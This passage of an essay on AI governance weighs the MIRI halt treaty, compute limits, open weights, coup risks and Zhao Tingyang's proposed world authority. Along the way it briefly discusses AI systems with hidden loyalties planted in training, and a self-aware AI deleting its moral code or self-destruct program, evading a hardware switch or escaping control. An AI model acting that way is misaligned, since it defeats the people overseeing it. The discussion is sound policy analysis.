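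But the inspectors can stay out of people's homes only as long as training dangerous models remains expensive. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and the draft lets anyone perform that many without monitoring. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that efficiency improves by about 400 per cent a year, which would shorten the time to about three years. Because computing also gets cheaper, he expects any given ability to cost about a tenth as much within about a year.

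The authority could keep lowering its limits, but it would then have to inspect ordinary office servers and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues don't know whether anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

Scher and colleagues propose banning research that makes training cheaper, which would require monitoring some people. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where former AI researchers work and place auditors inside organisations that look risky. The paper estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences. Monitoring 70,000 specialists would be far more limited than monitoring eight billion people, but it would still single people out for what they know, and the number who know enough would probably grow.

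Open weights cause a separate problem. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them, and that export controls then work only at certain chokepoints. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the treaty's limit and had released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues hope at most to stop people from retraining these models on a large scale, so they set a lower limit of 10²³ operations for further work on existing models.

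Licensing is even more vulnerable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, an American licence will have delayed the spread of its capabilities by a year at most. Washington would also struggle to stop publication at home, because Supreme Court rulings leave it only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, as Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*.

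Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. After that point, they say, an authority would have to control the use of models as well as their training, and by more invasive means. The American measures of June 2026 already controlled use, because Mythos and Fable were finished and the government was deciding who could have them. A model that is good at hacking is not a world-ending weapon, but policing how people use a model requires looking at what they ask it to do, which is closer to the freedom tag than counting chips is.

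### Where governments stood in late 2026

At the end of November 2026, no government had agreed to a halt or a joint laboratory. On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

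In September Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, having democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and seeking coordination with China while keeping export controls. In November he outlined legislation that included speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

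In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause in development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not get there first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If Lifland is right about how many years are needed, a slowdown by the United States alone cannot be enough, however well Congress designs it. Contact between the two governments was still at an early stage. Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

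On November 30 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans must always keep control of AI, and promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI is used for good and kept from bad actors. The announcement does not include limits on training, an inspectorate or penalties.

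Britain also plans to seek this agreement before it passes its own AI law, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports. That is risky because the plan needs both the United States and China, as Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out. The US government prefers voluntary arrangements with its own companies, and China is promoting its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

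### Resilience instead of control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think central control is the wrong goal. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They contrast non-proliferation, which means keeping powerful models out of most people's hands, with resilience, which means accepting that models will spread and strengthening society against misuse. They argue that the knowledge is already too widespread and costs are falling too fast for non-proliferation to last without increasingly harsh enforcement. Even if it did last, they argue, it would leave the world dependent on a few suppliers, so that one failure could hurt everyone. They would rather put defences where attacks land, such as email filters that can stop fraudulent messages whether or not an AI wrote them.

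Ball also thinks absolute control is out of reach, but he wants government to authorise several competing private bodies to certify AI companies. Companies that opt in would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. No single body would control the whole system, but a developer that didn't care about lawsuits could stay out.

Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, will be cheap to carry out and far too hard to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, as it may in computer security, attackers could have better tools for some time before defenders have repaired everything. This seems right, but it mainly supports a delay. The American order combines the two policies. It sets up a clearinghouse to find and patch software flaws, and it directs agencies to help rural hospitals and community banks get defensive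 tools, including covered models where appropriate. A few months' head start helps a bank that uses it to fix its software, but it helps much less against a pathogen and hardly at all against a superintelligence that nobody can switch off. How much central control people want therefore depends largely on which of these dangers they think are real.

### Could the controller seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar raise a different objection in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone seizing a state has always needed the help of soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse. Advanced AI could do their work, so their refusal would matter less. Davidson and his co-authors worry about AI systems that are loyal to a leader instead of the law, loyalties hidden in a system during training, and a small group having exclusive access to the strongest abilities in planning, hacking or weapons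 design. Central control makes exclusive access more likely, and it could let a hidden loyalty planted in one place spread to everything that depends on that place.

This objection is most serious for the single laboratory, which is designed around exclusive access. It also applies to licensing, where the government helps decide who gets a new model early. Conner gives the hypothetical example of an administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. The order's stated purpose for early access is to protect critical infrastructure, but under a secret framework voters would have trouble finding out about such a choice.

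The treaty is in a better position, because nobody is supposed to have the dangerous system while the halt lasts. Still, it would move the world's large clusters into registered sites. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that this makes the clusters easier to disable, but it would also make them easier to seize.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the monitoring, and suggest narrow powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards. Their main answer is that the present course is worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence and between one and ten people might then control it. This is a good argument against doing nothing. But those people would gain such power only if the superintelligence obeyed them, and Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to make it obey. On their own view, then, a loss of control is more likely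 than tyranny, so the risk of tyranny cannot be the main reason to accept the treaty's risks.

Davidson and his co-authors leave room for government involvement. They want several parties to share access to the strongest systems, and independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties. A laboratory or a licensing office could adopt both measures, but someone outside it would need the power to require them. Under the MIRI draft, the other member states can attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments, but the United States and China are free to ignore them.

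## Zhao's case for a world authority over AI, and whether it is a singleton

Zhao Tingyang wants an authority above both the United States and China, whereas the MIRI draft would leave them answerable only to each other. Since at least 2018 he has given AI as one of his main reasons. According to ChinAI, his essay of that year covered superintelligence and four nearer-term worries (a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, weakening ties between people, and AI weapons). Its translator, Jeffrey Ding, worked at the Oxford institute that Bostrom had founded. By 2021 Zhao had a longer argument that starts from the *Book of Changes*, an ancient Chinese divination manual, and ends with a world constitution.

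### From the *Book of Changes* to a world constitution

The *Book of Changes* contains the idea of *shengsheng* (生生), which loosely means flourishing and vitality. Zhao takes it as a principle of action: people make and do things so that life can continue, and therefore nobody may do anything that threatens the survival of the species. He connects it with the old word *zuo*, which means making or inventing. Ancient Chinese texts list the great inventions, including fishing nets, farming tools, boats, markets, calendars, writing and criminal law, and Zhao says people made all of them to secure their future. The lists also include coffins and ceremonial dress, which are harder to explain this way. Zhao thinks the oldest form of the character *zuo* shows a foot pushing down on a plough, though he admits the more common reading is a shirt collar.

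Zhao praises technologies such as modern medicine, tap water and washing machines. But he thinks that while new technology gave people more power over their future until 1945, some of it has since been able to take that future away. He names nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and now gene editing and AI. In his terms, people use one side of their reason to seek truth and, in technology, whatever is feasible, and another side to seek survival. They need both, but he says survival must set the limit, so nobody should develop a technology capable of destroying the species or civilization.

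Zhao calls the development of such technologies a gamble, because nobody can foresee or control where they lead, and he thinks it irrational for humanity to bet its existence. He sees the same kind of gambling in modern finance. He argues that money now depends on collective confidence instead of existing wealth, so markets trade in a future that nobody has guaranteed. In his view, sustaining that confidence takes constant growth, which comes mainly from new technology. Many economists would dispute this, but it helps explain why Zhao doubts that anyone will simply decide to stop developing such technologies.

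The rule is stricter than it first looks because it considers what a technology could do and ignores how likely that is. On a strict reading, it would have forbidden nuclear physics, including the work that produced hospital isotopes. It also counts only the risks of going ahead. Better AI might help to stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill billions, and a principle of continued life gives little guidance when both choices are dangerous. Bostrom's 2026 comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery supports the opposite view, since people who will die anyway may rationally accept a large risk for a cure. But Bostrom was writing from the standpoint of people now alive, while Zhao judges from the standpoint of the species, which has no illness that is sure to kill it soon. Refusing the operation is much more reasonable from Zhao's standpoint.

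Zhao blames the gambling on a mismatch between what is good for each and what is good for all. He traces it to modern European philosophy, which made every person a self-governing subject. He writes that humanity as a whole came to resemble one god and its members an assembly of gods, and that the two want different things. Because modern societies count value and benefit by the individual, the individual's calculation prevails over the common good. One of his examples is the prisoner's dilemma. Two suspects each get a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, so both inform and end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. Two AI companies that would both prefer a slower race are in much the same position.

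Zhao concludes that no existing form of public choice, including democracy, can produce collectively rational decisions. This goes too far, since governments did agree to phase out the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, though it helped that industry had substitutes. Bostrom makes the more careful claim that no mechanism reliably solves such problems, particularly when vital national security interests are involved. Advanced AI involves such interests, so Bostrom's claim is enough to support Zhao's argument.

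Zhao argues that once capital, technology and political power have joined together, moral criticism can no longer stop risky research. Capital and power could never have destroyed a civilization with simple tools, he writes, but they can with advanced technology. Because they can now do more than politics can, he thinks politics has to catch up. He wants a global constitution and a political system that enforces it, and he says that one of the most important uses of a tianxia system would be to limit dangerous technologies through global power. In *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of Zhao's 2022 book, Zhou reports that Zhao believes only a tianxia system can manage these risks.

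The word "only" is hard to defend because the premises, if right, support some authority that can enforce limits on all states, but do not favour Zhao's design over a treaty body or a world federation. His three constitutional ideas (no outside, relational rationality and Confucian improvement) describe how such an authority ought to behave, which is a separate question. His remark about capital, technology and power also counts against his conclusion. An authority able to limit the most advanced AI would have to understand it, inspect it and outmatch those who build it, so it would combine political power with technology more closely than any government does now.

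### Four safety conditions and a ban

By "super-AI" Zhao means an extremely powerful AI that is also aware of itself. He sets four minimum conditions for people to live alongside one:

- People and AI must not compete for energy and resources, so both would need a nearly unlimited supply, from highly efficient solar power or nuclear fusion.
- The AI must contain a self-destruct program that fires if the AI tries to change or delete its own programming, including the self-destruct program itself.
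- People must allow for extreme cases. The AI might crack the program, or it might malfunction and insist on destroying itself after people had come to depend on it.
- Nobody may develop an all-powerful AI capable of reflecting on itself.

Zhao's actual policy is the ban, which he calls the only sure method. The other three conditions mostly explain why he arrived at it, and do not work as separate safeguards. He ends his discussion of extreme cases by admitting that no program people could write would be foolproof, which leaves little reason to rely on the self-destruct device. If the ban holds, the other conditions are unnecessary, because there will be no super-AI to share the energy with.

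Zhao names the self-destruct device after the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. He hopes that a program could be similarly out of an AI's reach, so that even an AI that fully understood itself could not remove it. He admits that this is a philosopher's fancy. Gödel's theorem limits what a system can prove, but an AI can delete code without proving anything. It could also leave its own program untouched and write a new one without the device. A hardware switch of the kind Scher and colleagues mention for American and Chinese chips does not have that weakness, although a clever enough AI might still get around it or persuade someone to leave it off.

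Most AI-safety researchers would add a fifth condition, that the AI should have good values. Zhao rejects it for three reasons. People disagree about values, so an AI that learned one set would come to oppose or despise people who held another. An AI with values and emotions would probably make human conflicts worse. And a self-aware AI would put its own needs first and delete the moral code as people delete a computer virus. Zhao (2019) goes further in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, arguing that AI would be most dangerous if it could learn human desires, emotions and values, because all hostility comes from these. If super-AI does arrive, he hopes it will want nothing. He gives the example of the Monkey King in the novel *Journey to the West*, who remained a threat even when the gods imprisoned him under a mountain and stopped being one only when he became a Buddha.

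The point about disagreement is good, and it also applies to Zhao's own scheme, because somebody has to decide what the world's interest is. The other two points are weaker. If the AI's values are what it wants, it is unclear what further interests would make it resent them. A mind with no preferences would also have no reason to do the work people build AI for.

Zhao was no more confident in a later endorsement for a book on superintelligence by Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University. He wrote that every response strategy has shortcomings and may prove ineffective, and that he hopes time "will be willing to wait for humanity" (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence*, 2026).

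### Where Zhao and Bostrom part

Zhao and Bostrom both think that continued invention may produce something civilization cannot survive. Both doubt that improving people's morals will prevent it, and both think separate states are badly placed to stop it. Zhao speaks of the end of the species or of civilization, while Bostrom's "devastation" begins at a much lower level of harm. Bostrom deliberately set this threshold low, at a harm just bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He thinks that even people who value living in a sovereign state might prefer a world government if the alternative were as terrible as a nuclear holocaust.

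Bostrom and Zhao disagree about whom to fear. Bostrom's worst cases include a few private individuals who want to destroy everything, which leads him to consider cameras around everyone's neck. Zhao fears the rich and powerful. He expects that they may keep life extension and enhanced intelligence for themselves, hold their positions indefinitely and block everyone else from rising. The hopeless majority might then prefer mutual destruction, and he thinks such wars could end humanity before any super-AI does. On this view, dangerous individuals are largely a product of injustice, which resembles Ćirković's suggestion that a surveillance state creates some of its own enemies.

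An authority built on Zhao's diagnosis would watch laboratories, investors and governments, and could mostly leave private life alone, which counts in its favour. But it would not protect against a small group that used a capable model to design a pathogen for reasons unrelated to inequality, and it would be rash to assume that no such groups exist.

Zhao and Bostrom also disagree about what makes an AI dangerous. Zhao thinks the danger comes from self-consciousness and that capacity alone is harmless. He argues that every machine outdoes people at something, and nobody fears a self-driving car or AlphaGo Zero, the program that beats everyone at the board game Go. In his view, an AI becomes dangerous when it can examine and replace its own rules, especially if it can invent a language as flexible as a human one. Zhou explains that such a language would let the AI reinterpret and rebuild every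 program system, including its own. Bostrom's argument doesn't require self-awareness. He guesses that the black ball will be an AI of intermediate ability, such as a tool for designing biological weapons, and such a machine does what its user asks.

Zhao also objects to outcomes that Bostrom would count as good, such as the friendly, almost unnoticed machine singleton that Bostrom imagines. He thinks even a benevolent super-AI would be an overlord, and that people would survive under it but lose sovereignty over their own existence. He also worries that if milder AI systems supply every service, people will stop needing one another. Since he thinks a person exists as a person only through relations with others, he counts this as a loss of humanity itself. Bostrom's measure of devastation would not include this loss, because it counts deaths and economic output.

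### Zhao's limits on machines

Zhao thought in 2021 that humanity was safe for the time being, because existing AI was still a Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer that follows fixed rules one step at a time. Zhao argued that such a machine can compute but cannot think. It cannot invent rules, it gets stuck on paradoxes and on infinity, and no algorithm can make it reflect on itself unless scientists build that ability in. If asked for the last digit of pi, he wrote, it will go on calculating forever, while a person would drop the question.

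Current language models do not behave like this. When asked for the last digit of pi, they reply that there isn't one. Programs that read and rewrite their own code are also common, and Gödel's statement about arithmetic is itself a statement of arithmetic, so a formal system can express facts about itself without being extended.

Mathematics is a harder case. Zhao predicted that AI would one day answer questions such as Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He added that this would still be mere computation, since people had already put their thinking into these questions. The Riemann hypothesis is still unproved, but Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, so a machine could answer that question by repeating his proof.

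The Riemann hypothesis had been unsolved for more than 160 years when Zhao wrote, so a machine could not have settled it by repeating a known answer. It would have had to find something that everybody had missed, and if that counts as mere computation, so does much of what mathematicians do.

Infinity is also less of a barrier than Zhao supposes. He grants that people can prove theorems about infinitely many objects without being able to survey them all. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers takes a few lines, and a computer can check each line.

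A narrow version of his claim may still hold. A machine that proves a theorem stays within accepted logic and does not replace the rules of its own thinking with better ones, though human mathematicians hardly ever do that either.

Zhao's account of self-awareness has a more serious problem. He suggests that Turing chose conversation as the test of a thinking machine because language can describe itself, as when people write a dictionary or grammar in the language it explains. He infers that a machine able to answer questions at a human level of thought should be recognized as aware. Today's models can write grammars and discuss their own answers. Either they are already close to the kind of AI Zhao would ban, or fluent language is poor evidence of self-awareness, in which case he has no test for what he fears most.

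Machines without self-awareness may still escape human control, though Zhao says people can control any of them. Nobody thinks a computer virus is self-aware, yet it copies itself from machine to machine, and its author often cannot stop it from spreading. Even where people keep control, it matters which people. The hacking risk from Anthropic's Mythos came from what the model could do for whoever used it, and would have been the same whether or not Mythos was aware of anything.

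Most of Zhao's political argument still holds, because his premises about survival, collective choice and the power of capital do not depend on whether machines are conscious. If "self-aware" is replaced by "more capable than people and beyond their correction", the reasoning still works and becomes more urgent, because reaching the threshold no longer requires a scientific breakthrough that Zhao thought remote. But his reassurance about powerful AI without self-awareness fails, and his ban has the wrong target. An authority that policed only self-reflective AI would leave hacking and pathogen-design tools alone, and it would have to look for a property that nobody knows how to measure. Scher and colleagues fell back on counting chips because inspectors can count them, whereas inspectors judging whether a model reflects on itself could forbid or permit nearly anything.

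### A layer above the states

In the Berlin debate that Zhao and colleagues published, Zhao described the layer he would add above the states as a network of relations with a world constitution and its own institutions. The states would keep control of their domestic affairs. He said that he does not want a world state, and he called the "world citizen" a fiction because a world that does not yet exist politically cannot have citizens. He also said that one of his aims in rethinking tianxia was to remove the old hierarchy and the dominance of the centre.

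The upper layer would solve and control global problems. Zhao's list includes peace, clashes between civilizations, nuclear weapons, climate change, energy, AI, genetic technology, the internet, global finance, and human rights and duties. This goes well beyond dangerous technology, since energy, finance and the internet cover much of what a modern government does, and power over rights and duties could extend to almost any law.

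AI does not divide neatly between the layers either. A data centre stands on one country's land, uses its electricity, and may serve both its hospitals and its army. If each state decides which uses are domestic, it can exempt its own laboratory by declaring it domestic, whereas letting the upper layer decide leaves states only the powers it chooses to give them.

Bostrom requires a singleton to have supremacy over any challenger and control of such things as taxes and territory. These requirements help show how much power a singleton would hold.

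Zhao's system only partly meets the control condition. His list includes neither taxes nor borders, and states would still run schools, courts and police. But when asked in Berlin what a tianxia system would need materially, he named the internet, AI, quantum technology, controlled nuclear fusion and a global currency, possibly digital. Whoever issues the world's money has a lot of power over every national budget. AI is both something the system needs and something it must restrain.

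Zhao is less definite about supremacy. If everyone belonged to the system, external threats would disappear by definition, and the remaining threat would come from a powerful member that stopped obeying. Since Zhao faults the United Nations for having no power over states, his own system must have such power, at least on the subjects assigned to it. This is hard to reconcile with his wish for no dominant centre.

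Suppose the tianxia system bans a kind of AI and a large state keeps building it. If the system can stop that state, by cutting off its chips, by sanctions or by force, then no state can defy it on AI. It is then a limited singleton, supreme over AI while states remain independent in other matters. If it cannot stop the state and can only advise, like a second United Nations, the danger Zhao describes remains, since he himself argues that ethics is too weak to restrain capital and power and that separate interests do not add up to a common one.

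Limiting a singleton to AI is worthwhile because states with their own police, courts and taxes could organise resistance. Several of the corrections Bostrom described in 2005 would also still operate in domestic matters, since people could emigrate and compare one country's schools or hospitals with another's. Those corrections would not operate for AI, however. If the authority wrongly banned a useful line of medical research, no country could continue it and show that the ban was a mistake.

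These limits might also not last. Zhao and Bostrom both expect advanced AI to be decisive, which makes a world authority necessary but also unlikely to stay small. An authority that alone decides who may have such AI, and perhaps uses it for inspection and enforcement, would gradually become stronger than the states in everything else.

Zhao could try to escape the dilemma by saying that states will comply willingly, but this depends on whether cooperation can work without coercion. Even then, a tianxia that everyone had freely accepted and nobody wished to leave could be a singleton, though a much more pleasant one than a world police state. Bostrom says that if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same fundamental values, those values and the people who held them would together count as a single agency.

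The Zhou arrangement, in which two large states together could match the king's army, suggests another option. An AI authority with similar relative strength could stop one reckless country but would still have to fear a revolt if it became oppressive. This is the Zhou model's most useful contribution to the AI debate, because it lets people consider how much force each party has instead of choosing between a supreme authority and a powerless one.

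However, an authority of Zhou strength could not stop the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, if both decided to race. The balance of power would also have to stay where its designers set it. The Zhou king lost his advantage as the strongest states grew, and an advance in AI could shift military strength far more quickly. Someone would have to keep adjusting the balance, and whoever could do that would be close to supreme.

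### The missing companies

The reckless party in these examples has been a state, but in 2026 companies build the leading models. Christian Neuhäuser, a philosopher at the Technical University of Dortmund, said in Berlin that Zhao's book repeatedly criticises the rise of technological power but never mentions companies, although they make up more than two thirds of the world's 200 largest economic units. Neuhäuser regards the company as the most perfect form of an organisation that pursues its own interest in competition with others, which makes it look like the opposite of everything tianxia stands for.

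Neuhäuser asked how anyone could establish a tianxia system against the resistance of companies, and whether companies might be made to help. He could find no place for them in Zhao's order of tianxia, state and family, so he also asked whether they could exist inside the system and who would control them. Finally, he asked how people would organise large economic undertakings if the system did not allow companies.

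Zhao called this the most interesting of Neuhäuser's points and especially important. He said he was ashamed to have done little research on companies and lacked the wisdom to foresee the future of capitalism. He imagined, but said he was not predicting, that the highly developed "genes" of past civilizations, both capitalist and socialist, would survive and combine into a mixed civilization. In the reply as Zhao and colleagues record it, he does not discuss how a world authority would govern a company.

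This omission is serious because the theory blames the union of capital, technology and power, but its remedy leaves out capital. In June 2026 American export controls made Anthropic withdraw two models worldwide. To get the same result, a tianxia authority would have to ask Washington to give the order or give orders to Anthropic directly. If it asked Washington, it would depend on the goodwill of a state it was supposed to stand above. If it gave the orders itself, it would need inspectors on American soil, a court to hear the company's appeals and a way to collect fines, all of which most governments would consider domestic affairs.

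Zhao's scheme has one advantage here that he did not mention in his reply. A company that dislikes one country's rules can now threaten to move its data centres to another. If the political order included everyone, as his principle of no outside requires, the company would have nowhere to move them, and no government would have to weaken its rules for fear of losing the industry. But a laboratory's employees would have nowhere else to go either, including those who left because they thought the authority was wrong.

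## Relational rationality and the problem of enforcement

A world authority would need much less force if the states and companies under it mostly wanted to cooperate. Zhao hopes that they might because of relational rationality, his rule of choice that puts reducing mutual hostility and harm ahead of one's own gain. If the builders of frontier AI followed this rule, the authority could perhaps stay small, and it would matter less that Zhao's system seems to need either supreme power over AI or almost none.

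### From coexistence to mutual safety

Zhao derives the rule from what he thinks it means to exist. Zhao and colleagues record that he gave the argument in Berlin, when Luise Müller of the Dresden University of Technology asked what fair coexistence requires. First, he said, the mere fact that something exists raises no question. Questions began when people invented the word "not", because anyone who can say "not" can imagine things being otherwise and has to choose how to live. Second, whoever exists wants to go on existing and can do so only among other people, so coexistence comes before existence. Third, a person who wants to survive among others who could hurt him will avoid the worst dangers before he looks for advantages, so mutual safety comes first.

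Zhao (2012) gives the second step more support in *The Ontology of Coexistence*. He replaces Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" with "I do, therefore I am", because a person can think alone but almost anything he does involves somebody else. Zhao adds that the best things an individual can have, such as friendship, trust and a happy family, are ones nobody can enjoy alone.

This is true, but it only shows that everyone needs some other people. A state can depend on its citizens and trading partners and still benefit from a rival's ruin. To rule that out, Zhao relies on the rival's ability to hit back, writing that people can live only if they let others live, because otherwise "everyone will suffer from unbearable retaliation". The argument is strong only while each power has reason to fear the other's retaliation.

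Stefan Gosepath, a philosopher at the Free University of Berlin, pressed this point, arguing that if one member can dominate the rest for a long time, its rational choice is to keep them down. Zhao agreed completely, answering that morality exists only where everybody is weak. He thanked God that all human beings are weak, since this luck made civilization possible. A superintelligence that obeyed its owners could end that shared weakness. Zhao's derivation therefore gives both sides a reason to stop a race before anyone wins it, but it gives the winner no reason to treat the loser gently afterwards.

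### A race between two powers

Suppose two powers can each pause the development of more capable AI or race ahead. The payoffs below are invented, and higher is better. The first number in each pair is the payoff to the power choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to its rival.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Race** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A power that cares only about its own score will race. If the rival pauses, racing brings 4 instead of 3, and if the rival races, racing brings 1 instead of 0. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused.

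Zhao gives no formula for relational rationality. One fair way to quantify it is to score each outcome by the worse-off side's payoff, using one's own gain only to break ties. Both sides pausing then scores 3, both racing scores 1, and a one-sided race scores 0, whoever wins it. A relational power will therefore pause if it expects its rival to pause (3 is better than 0) and race if it expects its rival to race (1 is better than 0).

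- If both powers reason relationally and each knows that the other does, both pause and get 3.
- If only one does, the result depends on what it knows. If it wrongly trusts the rival, it pauses and gets 0 while the rival gets 4. If it sees through the rival, it races and both get 1.
- If neither does, both race and get 1.

So a power gains nothing by being the only one to reason relationally, and it may lose everything. With these payoffs, it should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 25 per cent likely to pause. If being left behind is a disaster, scored at minus 20 instead of 0, the threshold rises to about 48 per cent. It never passes 50 per cent, however large the loss, because this power weighs its rival's losses equally with its own. No government is that impartial, and a real one would want much better odds.

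The same table shows how relational rationality differs from three ideas that resemble it. An altruist who wants the highest total pauses whatever the rival does, since a total of 4 is better than 2 even when all 4 points go to the other side. Zhao's rule does not require this. Zhao distinguishes "live and let live", which he regards as ordinary cooperation, from the stronger principle "live if let live", which is conditional.

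Collective rationality treats the two powers as a single agent, which should obviously pause. But that conclusion gives no guidance to a power whose partner is not doing its part. Gosepath asked whether Zhao's reasoner thinks as an individual or as a member of a group. Zhao replied that there are three separate kinds of rationality, none of which replaces the others: individual, collective (which a community needs for its common decisions), and relational (for settling conflicts).

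Enlightened self-interest is the hardest to distinguish from relational rationality. An enlightened power counts only its own points, but it looks further ahead. Suppose the game repeats, and once one side races, both race from then on. Racing then earns 4 points once and 1 in every later round, while pausing together earns 3 each round. Pausing has at least as high an expected total as long as the chance of another round is at least one in three. Many rivals keep agreements this way without liking each other. This stops working if the winner of the race can prevent further rounds, which is what people fear about superintelligence.

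Zhao also defends his rule with what he calls the imitation test. In a world without government, players copy whatever strategy succeeds until nobody has an edge. A strategy is irrational if it defeats itself once everybody uses it. Racing fails this test because each side gets 1 when both race, though both could have had 3. Zhao also calls putting coexistence first a "stable evolutionary strategy", but this claim needs qualifying. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, when most individuals follow it, the few who behave differently cannot do better. Among powers that always pause, a single racer gets 4. Only powers that pause on condition that others do can hold out against it, and they must be able to tell who is racing.

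Still, the change in reasoning affects enforcement. An authority over self-interested powers has to punish. With the numbers above, it must take more than one point from any power that races to make pausing the better choice. Relational powers are instead in what game theorists call a stag hunt. Several hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone, and nobody wants to desert as long as he believes that the others will stay. Such powers mainly need reliable information, so an inspector who could only report what was running in each data centre might be enough, without any army or fines.

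### The lone destroyer

Relational rationality is most promising for an arms race between a few powers, the danger that Bostrom calls a safe first strike, because the powers know each other, can talk, and each have a lot to lose.

In his "easy nukes" case, where a technology lets small groups or single people cause mass destruction, the rule can do almost nothing. Suppose a million people have access to such a technology, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of using it. The chance that nobody uses it is 0.999999 to the millionth power, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that somebody does is about 63 per cent. With ten million people, it is above 99.9 per cent.

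Even if a moral campaign made each of the ten million people ten times less likely to act, the chance of a disaster would fall only to 63 per cent. Restricting access to ten thousand people would reduce it to about 1 per cent, even if none of them became less likely to act. The people most likely to act are also the least likely to respond to Zhao's reasons. Someone who wants to die in the attack does not fear retaliation, and he will not care that his strategy would be self-defeating if everybody copied it.

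Bostrom's two other cases lie somewhere between these. When billions of ordinary decisions add up to a disaster, as in his version of global warming, no single driver makes any one victim noticeably worse off. A relational citizen might vote for a carbon tax, but his feelings about his neighbours won't help him decide how far to drive. When the danger is a hidden flaw in a technology, there is no hostility to reduce. Zhao does say that relational reasoners are much more averse to risk than self-interested ones. This might help indirectly, since developers who were less afraid of each other could spend longer on testing.

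So even if every government adopted Zhao's rule, someone would still have to control access to the most dangerous systems, and police would have to deal with people who got hold of them anyway.

### Müller's question

Müller asked in Berlin how the kind of cooperation Zhao proposes could begin and last. She said that everyone has to be sure the others will follow the rule too, and that some people think only a central power can give that assurance, by punishing whoever refuses. She wondered whether Zhao meant to rely on altruism instead, on a central power that would come first and let altruism develop later, or on people somehow converging on the rule by themselves.

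In his reply, Zhao ruled out most of these. He said that stable rules come either from customs that have matured over a long time or from a strong authority. He distrusted political authority because it may turn into dictatorship, but he thought the selfish crowds behind markets and popular votes were just as dangerous. He considered altruism rare and too fragile to rely on, and doubted there would ever be enough altruists to keep a society in order. He hoped for an institutional arrangement that achieves Confucian improvement, in which one party gains only if all the others do, under a world constitution that has committees of experts check what the public chooses.

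He said that he lacked the wisdom to offer a strategy for putting the idea into practice, and that he would be worried to death if he were a politician with the job of building a good society. He also conceded that his argument for cooperation was purely theoretical. He suspected that no theory of human affairs is certain to work, because predicting social change may be harder than predicting earthquakes.

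Zhao deserves credit for the admission, but Müller's question is still open. A constitution and a voting scheme set the rules, but Zhao does not say who would enforce them, whereas the Zhou kings could send punitive expeditions.

Zhao sometimes writes as if the institution could do without a ruler. In *Tianxia*, an exchange with Régis Debray from the time of the coronavirus pandemic, he says that under tianxia "the system itself is king", and he compares it to Switzerland, where the centre in Bern mostly coordinates and some citizens cannot name their president. Debray, a French political philosopher who once advised President Mitterrand on foreign policy, answers that there can be "no unity without a unifying, dominating force". He asks which supreme court would guarantee a global constitution and who would appoint its judges.

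The Swiss example supports Debray more than Zhao. Modern Switzerland dates from 1848, the year after a short civil war in which most cantons broke up a separate alliance of seven others. Its president is weak, but federal law overrides cantonal law, and the federation has courts and an army. An AI authority on this model would not need a powerful chief executive, but it would need the means to overrule its members.

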